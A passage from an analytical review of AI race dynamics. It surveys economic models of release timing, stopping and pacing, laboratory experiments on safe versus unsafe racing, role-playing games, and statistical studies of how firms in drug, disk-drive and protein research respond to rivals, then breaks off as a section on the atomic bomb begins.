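A firm can also learn from a rival's launch whether its own product is likely to be safe, which gives it a reason to hold back. Choi and colleagues model two firms that each choose between releasing an AI product now and testing it privately for one more period. An early release shows everyone whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one. The firms' products are similar, so if one is safe, the other probably is too. The first firm to release gets a larger share of the market.

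Suppose that either both products are safe or neither is, that the chance they are safe is 70 percent, and that private testing is useless. A firm that releases now loses an expected 2 in the first period and earns 5 in the second if the products are safe. If its rival releases now, releasing too is worth 0.7 × 5 − 2 = 1.5. A firm that waits avoids the first-period loss and learns from its rival's release whether the products are safe. If a latecomer can still earn 4 from a safe product, waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so the firm waits. If a latecomer can earn only 1, waiting is worth 0.7, so the firm releases now.

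If both firms reason this way, neither releases, even when they would be jointly better off if both did. When private testing is good, firms learn little extra from a rival's launch but still lose customers to it, so they may release too early. Choi and colleagues also find cases in which each firm would wait if the other did, but rushes if it expects the other to rush. They call this a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". As the technology becomes riskier, firms typically go from releasing too early to releasing too little. At very high risk neither releases, which is also what they would choose together.

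Similarity between the products makes a rival's launch more informative, which is a reason to wait. But it also makes it more likely that both products are safe, and a head start is worth most when there is a safe rival to keep out. These effects concern only release dates, and a firm that waits to release may be developing as fast as ever, so a lack of releases is poor evidence that the race is slow.

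### Seeing a rival stop

If two developers each want to slow down provided the other does too, each needs to know whether its rival has slowed down. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Every advance by the leading firm risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. When the risk is low, a firm carries on whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

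If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some point, it is no longer worth it for a firm to continue once its rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes any further. Competition can still push the technology well past the point where a monopolist would stop.

When a stop takes time to notice, the firm that stops first loses ground, and it remains exposed to the disaster its rival may cause. If the delay is long enough, stopping first never pays, and both firms may race until disaster strikes. The average delay has to exceed

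(λ − α + β) / (rα),

where λ is the yearly disaster risk, α the growth in profit from a firm's own progress, β the loss of profit from its rival's progress and r the discount rate. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, λ = 1, so racing firms expect a disaster after one year on average, and α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1. The delay would then have to average more than 15 years. Even if the yearly risk were only just above 0.5, the lowest at which stopping makes sense in this example, it would have to be more than 5. Slow detection alone therefore seems a weak explanation for endless racing, at least between firms with these payoffs that know each other to be rational. And endless racing is only one of the possible outcomes in such a case, since the firms may also manage to stop together.

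When detection is fast, the remaining problem is that each firm would rather stop second. But a firm that holds out gains only until its rival notices, so shortening the detection delay proportionally reduces how far the technology overshoots the limit on average.

The problem is worse when firms distrust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that will never stop. Two rational firms can then coordinate either by both stopping at an agreed moment or by one stopping first and hoping that the other follows. Better monitoring helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival responds sooner. But it undermines the agreed stop, because each firm is tempted to carry on a little longer to check that the other has stopped. The faster a firm can check, the less it loses by waiting, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

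In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If detection takes more than 2.3 years on average, an agreed stop can work. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, so cutting the detection time from three years to one would remove their only way to stop. Below seven months, a firm can gain by stopping first, and a halt becomes possible again.

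This is the exception mentioned at the start, and it looks narrow. With these numbers, it arises only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7 and 12 percent. A firm that puts the chance at 20 percent can only benefit from better monitoring. Below 5 percent, even instant detection wouldn't help, so the firms would first need some reason to trust each other.

### Slowing to a safe pace

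Stopping for good is a drastic form of restraint. In September 2026, while the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, analyzed firms that can slow down and speed up again as they like. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. Disaster can strike only while the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety. A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate

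exp(aA − bB).

Let a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, and let safety advance at half the maximum speed, so g = 0.5. A year of racing then raises a firm's own profit by about 35 percent, and a year of racing by its rival lowers it by about 10 percent. When two tied firms both race, profits grow at a rate of a − b = 0.20 a year. When both keep pace with safety, which Fudenberg and Koh call *pacing*, they grow at half that rate, 0.10. Racing therefore adds 0.10 a year to growth and exposes the firms to disaster. Tied firms do better by pacing if the effective disaster risk exceeds

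(1 − g)(a − b) = 0.10 a year.

The effective risk is the constant yearly risk that would be just as bad for the firms as the actual risk, which may rise as the technology gets further ahead of safety.

The firms can't sustain pacing when the yearly risk of disaster is below 0.10. That threshold is reckless from anyone else's point of view. At a constant risk of 0.09 a year, the chance of disaster within ten years is 59 percent, yet the firms would keep racing because in this model they count only their own lost profits.

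When the effective risk is just above 0.10, both firms prefer pacing but may still race. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, it avoids the risk for a while but gives up growth of (1 − g)a = 0.15 a year, which is 0.05 more than if the rival slowed down too. At an effective risk of 0.12, the leader therefore keeps racing, and so does its rival. With a constant risk and a discount rate of 0.25, pacing would be worth 6.7 times a firm's current yearly profit and racing only 5.9 times. Above 0.15 this trap disappears, because the leader would slow down at least briefly even if its rival never did.

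| Effective disaster risk per year | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing, but not racing by both firms at every stage |

In the table, each firm can see the other's capability at all times. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's new system only when it is deployed, after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret, and by the time its rival notices and races too, the first firm has a lasting lead. A longer delay makes this lead larger and secret racing more tempting.

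The delay that pacing can survive depends heavily on the risk. With a discount rate of 0.25, pacing can survive a delay of up to eight months at a constant risk of 0.105 a year, about 17 months at 0.11, and a little over three years at 0.12. At 0.15 or more, it can survive any delay, because the danger is enough to deter firms from racing secretly. Below 0.10, even the shortest delay rules it out. Visibility matters most at intermediate risk, where firms are willing to restrain themselves but are easily tempted to race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on systems before deployment.

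This model assumes that a system neither earns money nor causes disasters until it is deployed. If undeployed systems could also do harm, secret racing would be more dangerous than it is in the model, but that danger would also make it less tempting to firms.

Armstrong and colleagues' teams and these firms can both see a rival's capability, but with opposite results. The teams choose once and can't respond to each other afterwards, so they can use the information only to decide how much to skimp on safety. The firms that pace keep watching, so they can use it to check whether a rival is keeping its side of the bargain. A single announcement that shows how good a system is resembles the teams' situation, while regular inspection resembles the firms' and needn't involve showing anything to the public.

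Some proposals for openness would also have developers share their methods. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. If every laboratory published its findings about capabilities at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. This is an ideal case, since a laboratory that withheld only its best idea could still pull ahead. In Gan's illustrative calculation, three racing laboratories without such openness get through a period of AI "takeoff" in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on the share of resources going to research. Gan also finds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September 2026, wouldn't slow the race in the model. The accord provides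 for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so each laboratory would gain as much from speeding up as before.

### Warnings from a competitor

A developer may also discover that the technology is more dangerous than its rivals think. Warning them ought to help, since a higher risk favors pacing in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. But the rivals have reason to doubt the warning, because the developer would benefit if they slowed down.

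*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two laboratories that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because the laboratories fear losing their place in the race, they demand very strong evidence before they act, so even a compelling warning may not produce a joint response. A laboratory that discloses only its most alarming evidence to make the danger look greater can also destroy the other's trust in what it shares.

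Public disasters don't have this credibility problem, since nobody needs to take a competitor's word for them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) nevertheless gives a reason to doubt that a limited AI accident, or "warning shot", would persuade developers to cooperate, as some people expect. In its model, the winner takes nearly everything, so developers that raise their estimate of the damage are still under almost as much pressure to be first. Under some beliefs about themselves and their rivals, they even speed up. An accident slows the race only if it is bad enough to change the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to make developers liable for harm. This result depends on second place being nearly worthless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower still earns a profit, which a disaster would end, so news of a greater danger alone can make pacing possible.

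*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* partly addresses the problem of making private warnings credible. A warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself. Such a rival is probably also close in capability, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect both sides in a decisive race to cut the most corners when their capabilities are close.

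## Laboratory experiments and role-playing games

The models assume that developers work out their best move and expect their rivals to do the same. To see how people actually behave, experimenters have had volunteers play small versions of these races. Among the experiments below, a one-minute contest in pressing two keys most cleanly isolated the effect of news about a rival.

### Whether followers give up

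Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, *Racing with Uncertainty*, predicts that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts fall as the gap widens. Zizzo (2002), in an experiment published under the same title, had people play the race. Leaders invested no more than their followers, excluding followers who were far behind, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap grew. Tied players invested more near the finish, as the model predicts. But Zizzo also found that investment generally rose with a player's progress, a pattern he couldn't explain. The tied players may therefore have invested more because they were near the finish rather than because the race was close.

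*Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) tested races with a series of prizes and no finishing line. In theory, a small change in the parameters of such a race determines whether the two sides keep competing or one becomes an entrenched leader, in which case total research falls. The players' strategies varied much less than the theory predicts. One side became entrenched in most versions of the game, including some where the theory predicts lasting competition.

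In an earlier version of the paper, Breitmoser and colleagues reported that investment was highest when the rivals were close. They found that rivalry, meaning a wish to beat the other player for its own sake, had little to do with this. They could explain the pattern with players who look only at the current state of the race, pursue their own earnings and sometimes make mistakes, though less often when a mistake would lose them more money. So a burst of effort in a close race is not by itself evidence of strong feelings about the rival.

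The laboratory results in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* agree with those of Breitmoser and colleagues, and together they give some support to the prediction that close races are the most intense. The evidence on discouragement is less clear. Followers in Zizzo's races kept investing, which fits badly with the extreme prediction that any head start makes the follower quit. In other kinds of contest, players who are far behind do seem to lose heart, and learning where they stand can be enough to discourage them. Berger and Pope (2011), in *Can Losing Lead to Winning?*, cite an experiment by Müller and Schotter in which some of the less able participants more or less stopped trying after they learned how abilities were distributed.

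### Whether being slightly behind helps

Berger and Pope argue that a small deficit has the opposite effect. People often treat a rival's score as a target, and they dislike falling short of a target more than they enjoy beating it by the same amount. Someone who is just behind should therefore try harder than someone who is just ahead.

Berger and Pope first tested whether trailing slightly at halftime helps basketball teams win, using 18,060 National Basketball Association (NBA) games and 45,579 college games. Each extra point at halftime normally adds three or four percentage points to a team's chance of winning, so a team one point behind should win 6 to 8 percentage points less often than a team one point ahead. But NBA teams one point behind won 50.4 percent of the time, slightly more often than their opponents. Berger and Pope estimated that trailing raised a team's chance of winning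 by 5.8 to 8.0 percentage points in the NBA, relative to the trend, and by 2.1 to 2.5 points in college games.

Berger and Pope then ran the key-pressing contest with 111 participants, who alternated between pressing "a" and "b" as fast as they could for two 30-second periods. Participants won $3 if they beat an earlier player's total. Between the periods, some learned that they were one point behind, some learned that they were one point ahead, and some learned nothing about the score. The scores were real, because the researchers had enough earlier players on file to match each participant with a suitable opponent. Participants who heard that they were behind sped up more than either of the other groups. Those who heard that they were ahead sped up about as much as those who heard nothing.

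This is a small demonstration effect, in which people learned only about their rival and nothing about the task or the prize. But the effect had to last only 30 seconds, and nobody had to pay for the extra effort.

A later study casts doubt on the basketball result. *Does Losing Lead to Winning?* (Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2020) examined 185,268 matches in Australian football, American football, rugby and basketball. On average, trailing slightly at halftime added 1.2 percentage points to a team's chance of winning, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.8 to 3.3. Without the games Berger and Pope used, the estimate was zero, give or take 2.5 points. If the true average effect were 5.8 points, a sample this size would almost certainly reveal it. For the NBA seasons Berger and Pope studied, the new estimate was 8.3 points, even larger than theirs, but for the league's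 other seasons it was only 0.9. Klein Teeselink and colleagues conclude that the original finding was most likely due to chance.

They don't dispute the laboratory result, but they suggest why it might not apply to sport. Basketball players see the score change every few seconds, so a spurt by the trailing team may soon put it in front. An experienced leading team will also expect the spurt and prepare for it, whereas the key-pressers played once, against a fixed score. The second point matters more for technological races, in which the leader usually hears about the follower's efforts sooner or later. Match results also won't show the extra effort if a close score spurs both teams equally, because neither gains an advantage.

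### Safe and unsafe development

Players in these contests could only choose how hard to try. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han studied a race in which players could also gain speed by taking risks. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and paired them. Each participant played a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which advanced the company by one step, and Unsafe development, which advanced it by one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and, from the fifth on, had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds.

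Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. Players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. At the end, the player who had advanced furthest won another 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them.

Unsafe development carried the risk of a setback, in which the winner lost everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a cap of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk. Players who tied faced the same kind of risk, but losers faced none. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, unlike the disasters in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

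Two players who always chose Safe would earn an average of 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would earn 61 points each with the cap at 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. Even in the 90 percent group, players chose Unsafe in 56 percent of their decisions after the first round.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting the data, and the data supported none of them. They expected players to be more careful with a cap of 90 percent than with one of 60, but the share of Unsafe choices was 56 percent in both groups. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't. They added the 10 percent group after seeing how people played, and the share in that group was 64 percent. Nationality complicates that comparison, because 69 percent of the players in the added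 group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. In regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

The results that gave the paper its title come from exploratory analyses, which Fernández Domingos and Han devised after the main hypotheses had failed. These analyses used 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onward. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the rival in the previous round. Its coefficient in the most detailed regression is 0.607, so the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, this raises the probability of choosing Unsafe from 50 to 65 percent. These figures apply to players who had just chosen Safe themselves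 and whose position in the race was average. In simpler regressions, which average over these conditions, the odds are about 2.3 times as high.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. In the same detailed regression, the coefficient for each step that a player is ahead is −0.296, so players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Another coefficient, of +0.466, reverses the relationship for players who had just chosen Unsafe. Summing the coefficients for each of the four possible cases gives the following pattern.

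| Choices in the previous round | Odds of choosing Unsafe, per step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both players Safe | 34 percent higher |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 8 percent higher |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 16 percent lower |
| Both players Unsafe | 19 percent lower |

Only the first row clearly agrees with the title, and that result is barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.048). It is no longer significant if the regression leaves out what each player did in the first round (p = 0.113). The reversal for players who had just chosen Unsafe has stronger statistical support (p = 0.011). Players chose Unsafe more often than Safe, so the bottom two rows describe the more common situation.

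In the regressions that don't separate these cases, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. This doesn't refute the title either, because players inclined to choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so, which makes leaders look reckless even if leading makes everyone a little more careful.

Both findings are weaker in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline. The coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.28, and neither that effect (p = 0.057) nor the effect of the player's position (p = 0.064) is significant at the 5 percent level. In some pairs, both players may have favored Unsafe throughout, which would look like copying in an analysis without separate baselines. The evidence that players respond to a rival's conduct is still stronger than the evidence that they respond to being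 behind, because the first effect appears in every version of the main regressions, but the difference is smaller than those regressions alone suggest.

Even if a player's position in the race reliably affected how much risk they took, fear might not be the cause. Losers can't suffer a setback, so a player who is sure of losing can choose Unsafe at no risk and earn 1.4 points more in every round, while a player who is sure of winning has 100 points to protect. Someone with no feelings about the rival would therefore have good reason to take more risks when far behind.

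Copying an Unsafe rival could well be a sign of fear. A player who stays Safe while the rival goes Unsafe loses half a step each round, so a player who is level, or even ahead, may switch to avoid falling behind later. Fear of falling behind would then matter more than being behind. But people also copy each other's last move in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other and nobody is racing, so the copying may not come from fear. Fernández Domingos and Han point out this resemblance. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing some players only the rival's moves and others only the score. Everyone in this experiment saw both, so its results can't be used to separate the explanations or to determine how people would have played without any information about the rival.

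Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. Two of its four strategies always make the same choice, and the other two open with Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. The model reproduces the broad differences between the three groups even though none of its strategies depends on who is ahead, which is one more reason to doubt that position was the main influence. However, the model fits best when higher-earning strategies spread hardly any faster than the rest, so the fit is only weak evidence for any particular strategy.

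### Role-playing the future of AI

Role-playing games allow far more choices than Safe and Unsafe. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the strategy of AI development, participants take on roles and act out a possible future. It began in 2018 and was free-form until mid-2019. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which drew on the first 30 events, proposed using such games to identify critical decisions and research gaps, educate people, and raise awareness.

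*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects lessons from 43 later games, which took almost 200 hours to play. The lessons come from three senior facilitators who ran the games over four years. A specialist in eliciting expert judgment questioned them in a structured way.

Role-playing games are a reasonable way to find ideas. A participant improvising as a minister or a chief executive may try something that no modeler has thought of, such as offering a rival a deal in the middle of a crisis. If people who have never met make similar moves, those moves are worth including in a model or an experiment.

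A role-playing game such as *Intelligence Rising* doesn't test how technological races work, because whoever writes the rules has to decide how AI advances and how much a lead is worth, and the formal models disagree about both. If the rules make a small lead decisive, it makes sense for players to race, but their racing isn't evidence that a small lead would be decisive in reality. One stated purpose of *Intelligence Rising* is to make participants aware of catastrophic and existential risks from AI, which may also affect how they play. A facilitator who remembers other players rushing after a leader's breakthrough also can't tell whether they would have rushed anyway. To find out, the organizers could run the same scenario many times and announce the breakthrough in only half of the games.

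### Stakes, players and entry

The prizes in these contests were small, £2 in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment and $3 in Berger and Pope's. This need not matter if the costs were small in proportion, since the models depend on the ratio between the two. But a volunteer who gives up usually has nothing better to do until the session ends, whereas a company that abandons a project can use its engineers and money elsewhere, so laboratory followers may hang on longer than real ones would. On the other hand, losers only went home with a little less money, so they had no reason to feel the fear that keeps a badly placed follower going in an arms race. That may make laboratory followers give up sooner, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

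A two-player race can't show how followers respond to one another. In a larger field, a follower that has no hope of catching the leader may still race the others for second place, so one company's breakthrough could discourage all its rivals from chasing first place without reducing their effort. A follower may also hold back in the hope that somebody else will challenge the leader.

The volunteers also acted for themselves, and Fernández Domingos and Han gave each player up to two minutes per decision. An organization may react more slowly than a person, or more strongly if its engineers already wanted more money and can use a rival's advance to ask for it. The players' inexperience matters too. Of the 471 people they recruited, 27 failed a test of whether they understood the instructions, and many more ran out of time before the race began. The rest played a single race, while the heads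 of AI companies have watched their rivals through many releases and may have learned when to respond to a rival's advance.

The largest gap in these experiments concerns the decision to enter a race. The participants studied by Zizzo, by Berger and Pope, and by Fernández Domingos and Han were all in the contest from the start and knew that it could be won, so they learned nothing from a rival's progress about whether the goal was feasible. These experiments can therefore help to explain why a developer already at work speeds up or eases off, but not why a new one starts. An experimenter could fill part of this gap cheaply by offering volunteers the chance to pay for a place in a race toward a goal that might be impossible, and telling half of them that somebody has already reached it.

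## Statistical studies of how rivals respond

Companies have far more at stake in a race than volunteers playing for £2, but researchers cannot randomly choose which companies hear about a rival's progress. Researchers therefore need another way to tell whether a firm is reacting to a rival or to something all the firms saw at once, such as a scientific discovery.

### Matching a rival's budget

Economics textbooks often use two drug companies to illustrate a patent race. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) tested whether such companies really race, using internal data from ten of them over more than 17 years. The data covered each company's spending on narrow research programs, such as ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure. Cockburn later wrote in *Risk and Return* (Office of Health Economics, 1999) that the ten companies did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical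 research.

To allow for shared opportunities, Cockburn and Henderson identified the 100 most cited life-science papers of each year and treated each as a discovery that might have led every company to pursue the same research. Spending on the same kind of drug was only weakly correlated across companies, and the correlation disappeared once they accounted for such opportunities. Changes in spending weren't correlated either. The best predictor of a program's budget was its budget the year before.

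They also looked for signs that rivals' discoveries left fewer for others to make, as in a race for a single prize, but found the opposite. A company whose competitors' output of important patents per dollar was 10 percent above average was itself about 2 percent more productive than average, probably because research findings spread between companies.

These results count against the idea that drug companies simply match each other's spending, but they are weaker evidence about demonstrations. The program budgets were confidential, so a company may have failed to react to a rival's spending because it couldn't see it. An average can also hide opposite reactions if close followers spend more and distant ones spend less. Cockburn points out that if a head start makes the other firms give up, their budgets will look unrelated to the leader's. The study covers only drug discovery, and competition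 may work differently once a drug reaches clinical trials.

### News about the technology and news about the rival

Companies can follow each other's clinical trials because they have to register trials publicly and usually announce when they abandon a drug. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) uses these announcements to study how companies react to a competitor's failure. The data cover 10,639 phase II projects between 1997 and 2014, each for one drug aimed at one disease. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients.

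Krieger could measure news about competition separately from news about the technology. When a drug that treats the same disease through a different biological mechanism fails, a company has one fewer competitor but learns little about its own drug. If the failed drug instead used the same mechanism against a different disease, the company has reason to doubt its own technology but faces as many competitors as before.

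| Rival's abandoned drug | Rate at which companies dropped their own project in the next six months |
|---|---|
| Same disease, different mechanism | No significant change |
| Different disease, same mechanism | 17 percent higher |
| Same disease, same mechanism | 109 percent higher |

Companies normally dropped 1.2 percent of projects per quarter, so the last row implies a rate of about 2.5 percent. In 2018, for example, after Incyte announced the failure of its cancer drug epacodastat, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism and cited that failure as context for its decision. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of its own drug of this type.

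Two drugs that share a mechanism might also fail at about the same time because the mechanism doesn't work. To address this, Krieger compared projects with others of the same age, aimed at the same disease, whose developers had not just learned of a rival's failure. He found no rise in terminations during the three quarters before a rival's announcement. The effect was about the same size among projects too young to have finished their own trials, which typically lasted more than two years. A company can still see worrying side effects before its trial ends, but these checks make it unlikely that a shared flaw explains the whole effect.

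On average, then, companies reacted to what a failure revealed about the technology, not to the loss of a competitor. But when few other companies were working on the same disease, a company was more likely to continue after a rival with a different mechanism dropped out, presumably because it could expect a larger share of the market. News about a rival may therefore matter more in a field with only a few serious developers.

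The effect on the industry was modest, because only about a tenth of projects had a rival fail with the same mechanism against the same disease. Krieger estimates that if companies couldn't learn from their rivals' failures, there would have been 129 fewer terminations out of 2,550, or about 5 percent. The estimate is rough because companies would also have started different projects.

Whether success has a similar effect is unknown. Krieger explains that successes are harder to study because companies may reveal them over several announcements, leaving no clear date for the news. The responses may also differ in speed, because a company can stop a trial almost at once but needs money and staff to speed one up.

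### Why firms that are behind may innovate more

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied successful products in the disk-drive industry. Firms that trailed the leader innovated more, even after he controlled for technological opportunity, financing constraints and the turnover of firms. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use and when many firms were entering the industry. In both cases firms have less reason to watch a particular rival, which supports the view that competition, and not just shared opportunity, caused the pattern. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites two other studies, Khanna (1995) and Czarnitzki and Kraft (2004), that also found that firms tried harder when they were behind.

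This is the reverse of Grossman and Shapiro's result, in which the follower never sped up after falling behind. A different model, which Reinganum published in 1983, explains the follower's faster pace by what each firm already earns. Suppose the leader earns 10 a year from the best drive on the market and a follower earns 2 from an older one. If a still better drive would earn either of them 12, the leader gains 2 by inventing it and the follower gains 10. The follower therefore has the stronger incentive, even if it learned nothing from the leader's latest product.

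The economist Mitsuru Igami estimated a model of disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998, when established firms moved to new technology later than newcomers did. Established firms had lower costs and good reason to move first, but a new drive would have taken sales from their old ones. Igami estimated that this loss of sales explained at least 51 percent of the difference in timing. The study did not compare leaders with followers, but a leader also has more existing sales to lose.

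Product cycles could also produce Lerner's pattern. A firm takes the lead when it releases the best drive, and its next release may then be two years away. The firm behind is more likely to be due for a release, so it will seem to respond to the leader even if both are following schedules they set long before.

In the 1970s and 1980s, disk-drive makers close behind the leaders tended to catch up, while those further behind were more likely to leave the industry. This fits the prediction that close followers compete harder and distant ones become discouraged, although weak firms fail for many reasons besides seeing a rival's product.

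### Hurrying without seeing the rival

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often can't see how far their competitors have got, but they know which proteins other scientists are likely to want. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied how this affects the biologists' work. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data.

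Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, based on facts known in advance, such as the protein's type and the number of earlier papers about it. Teams working on proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 60 percent (4 percentage points) more likely to end up in a race than teams working on proteins at the 10th. They also finished more than two months faster, and the quality of their results was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

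Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins have worse structures because they are harder to solve well. Controlling for complexity made little difference. They then examined structural-genomics groups, which governments fund to deposit a wide range of structures and whose scientists care less about publishing first. If difficulty explained the poor quality of important structures, quality should fall as steeply with potential in these groups as in other laboratories, but it fell less. Because the groups may differ from other laboratories in other ways, Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Scientists who believed that competition was strong reported working faster and doing fewer quality checks.

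Together these tests make a good case that competition causes the haste. But the scientists rush because they expect a rival, before any competitor has demonstrated anything, much like the firms in Fudenberg and Tirole's model of preemption. The haste is expensive because improving a poor structure usually takes a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such improvements since 1971.

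A team that publishes first gives its rivals a demonstration. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that the losing team was only 2.6 percent less likely to publish its own work. Most losing teams carry on, but many had probably done most of the work already, so their persistence doesn't show that a newcomer would enter a field after seeing someone else succeed.

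### Simultaneous invention

Two teams can reach the same result at about the same time without either reacting to the other. Inventors have often produced important technologies nearly simultaneously, according to a review of Hill and Stein's work in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars review new research. These inventors may have read the same papers or waited for the same instrument to become good enough.

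Simultaneous invention doesn't rule out a demonstration effect. Charles Darwin had worked on natural selection for about twenty years when, in 1858, he received a manuscript from Alfred Russel Wallace describing much the same theory. Hill and Stein write that Darwin was distraught. The manuscript hurried him into publishing a theory he already had, and *On the Origin of Species* appeared the following year.

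The same thing can happen when companies train AI models. Suppose two companies receive a new generation of chips in January and each needs nine months to train a model on them. Both models will be ready in October. If one company releases its model three weeks after the other, the second release will look like a response to the first. Shared staff and published methods can have the same effect.

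### Releasing a model sooner and developing it sooner

The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many AI tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its 2026 table, the lead on this index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed in front for about seven weeks.

This shows that the race is close, but not that the companies are reacting to each other. Seventeen changes in about 28 months also average one every seven weeks. If the changes had come at random at that rate, the median gap would have been about five weeks, because random timing produces many short gaps and a few long ones. If a new leader usually provoked a quick and successful reply, there would be even more short gaps. The actual changes were, if anything, more evenly spaced than random ones would be, although 17 are too few to be confident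 of this. Replies that fell short of first place don't count as changes in the lead, so the table can't show whether they were common.

No study seems to have tested whether AI releases cluster after a rival's release, and releases can appear to cluster by chance. If five companies each release four models a year at random times, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one of the other four will release something in the two weeks after any given launch. To show that companies respond to rivals' launches, a researcher would have to find clustering well beyond this level and rule out shared causes such as new chips. A lack of clustering wouldn't show that companies ignore their rivals, since a company may react to a rival's launch by delaying its own until the publicity has died down.

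Even when a company does react to a rival, it may change only the release date. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 May and plans to release it on 1 July, but a rival's launch in late April leads it to release on 6 May. The model comes out eight weeks early, but its development was no faster. If the company's next model was due in December, it will still arrive then, after a gap of seven months instead of five. If the rival's launch also led the company to hire more researchers or buy more chips, the next model might arrive in October.

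When a company releases a model early, customers get it sooner, other developers see the demonstration sooner, and the company may skip some of its tests, as the structural biologists did. But early release doesn't let anyone build a more capable system sooner unless other developers learn something from it. Estimates of counterfactual acceleration therefore have to specify whether they refer to release or development. The two dates can be far apart, as when DeepMind kept Gopher unpublished for a year.

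To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know when each company started and finished training its models over several releases. Adapting Krieger's method, the researcher could take launches that surprised the industry and compare developers for which the news was highly relevant with others that had access to the same chips and published methods but worked on something else. If only the first group then trained its later models sooner, the launch would be a plausible cause. A similar comparison could test whether companies' spending plans follow their rivals' announcements, which nobody seems to have studied systematically for AI. Spending plans often rise together simply because demand for AI is growing.

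In May 2026, Epoch AI also estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind closed ones. This gap could be the time it takes to copy a demonstration, or developers with fewer chips could be making the same progress a little later without paying any attention to the leaders. What happened if the leaders stopped releasing models would show which explanation was right. Developers that depended on those releases would slow down, while those working independently would carry on and eventually overtake the last model the leaders had shown.

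## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939–1950

Historians have the decrees, letters and intelligence reports from the first nuclear weapons projects, so they can often tell when each project began and what its government knew about its rivals at the time. Companies rarely disclose either. The United States built its atomic bomb out of fear of a German bomb that nobody had seen. The Soviet Union knew about the American project from its spies, but it began an all-out effort only after Hiroshima. The United States decided to develop the hydrogen bomb five months after the first Soviet atomic test.

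### Fear of a German bomb

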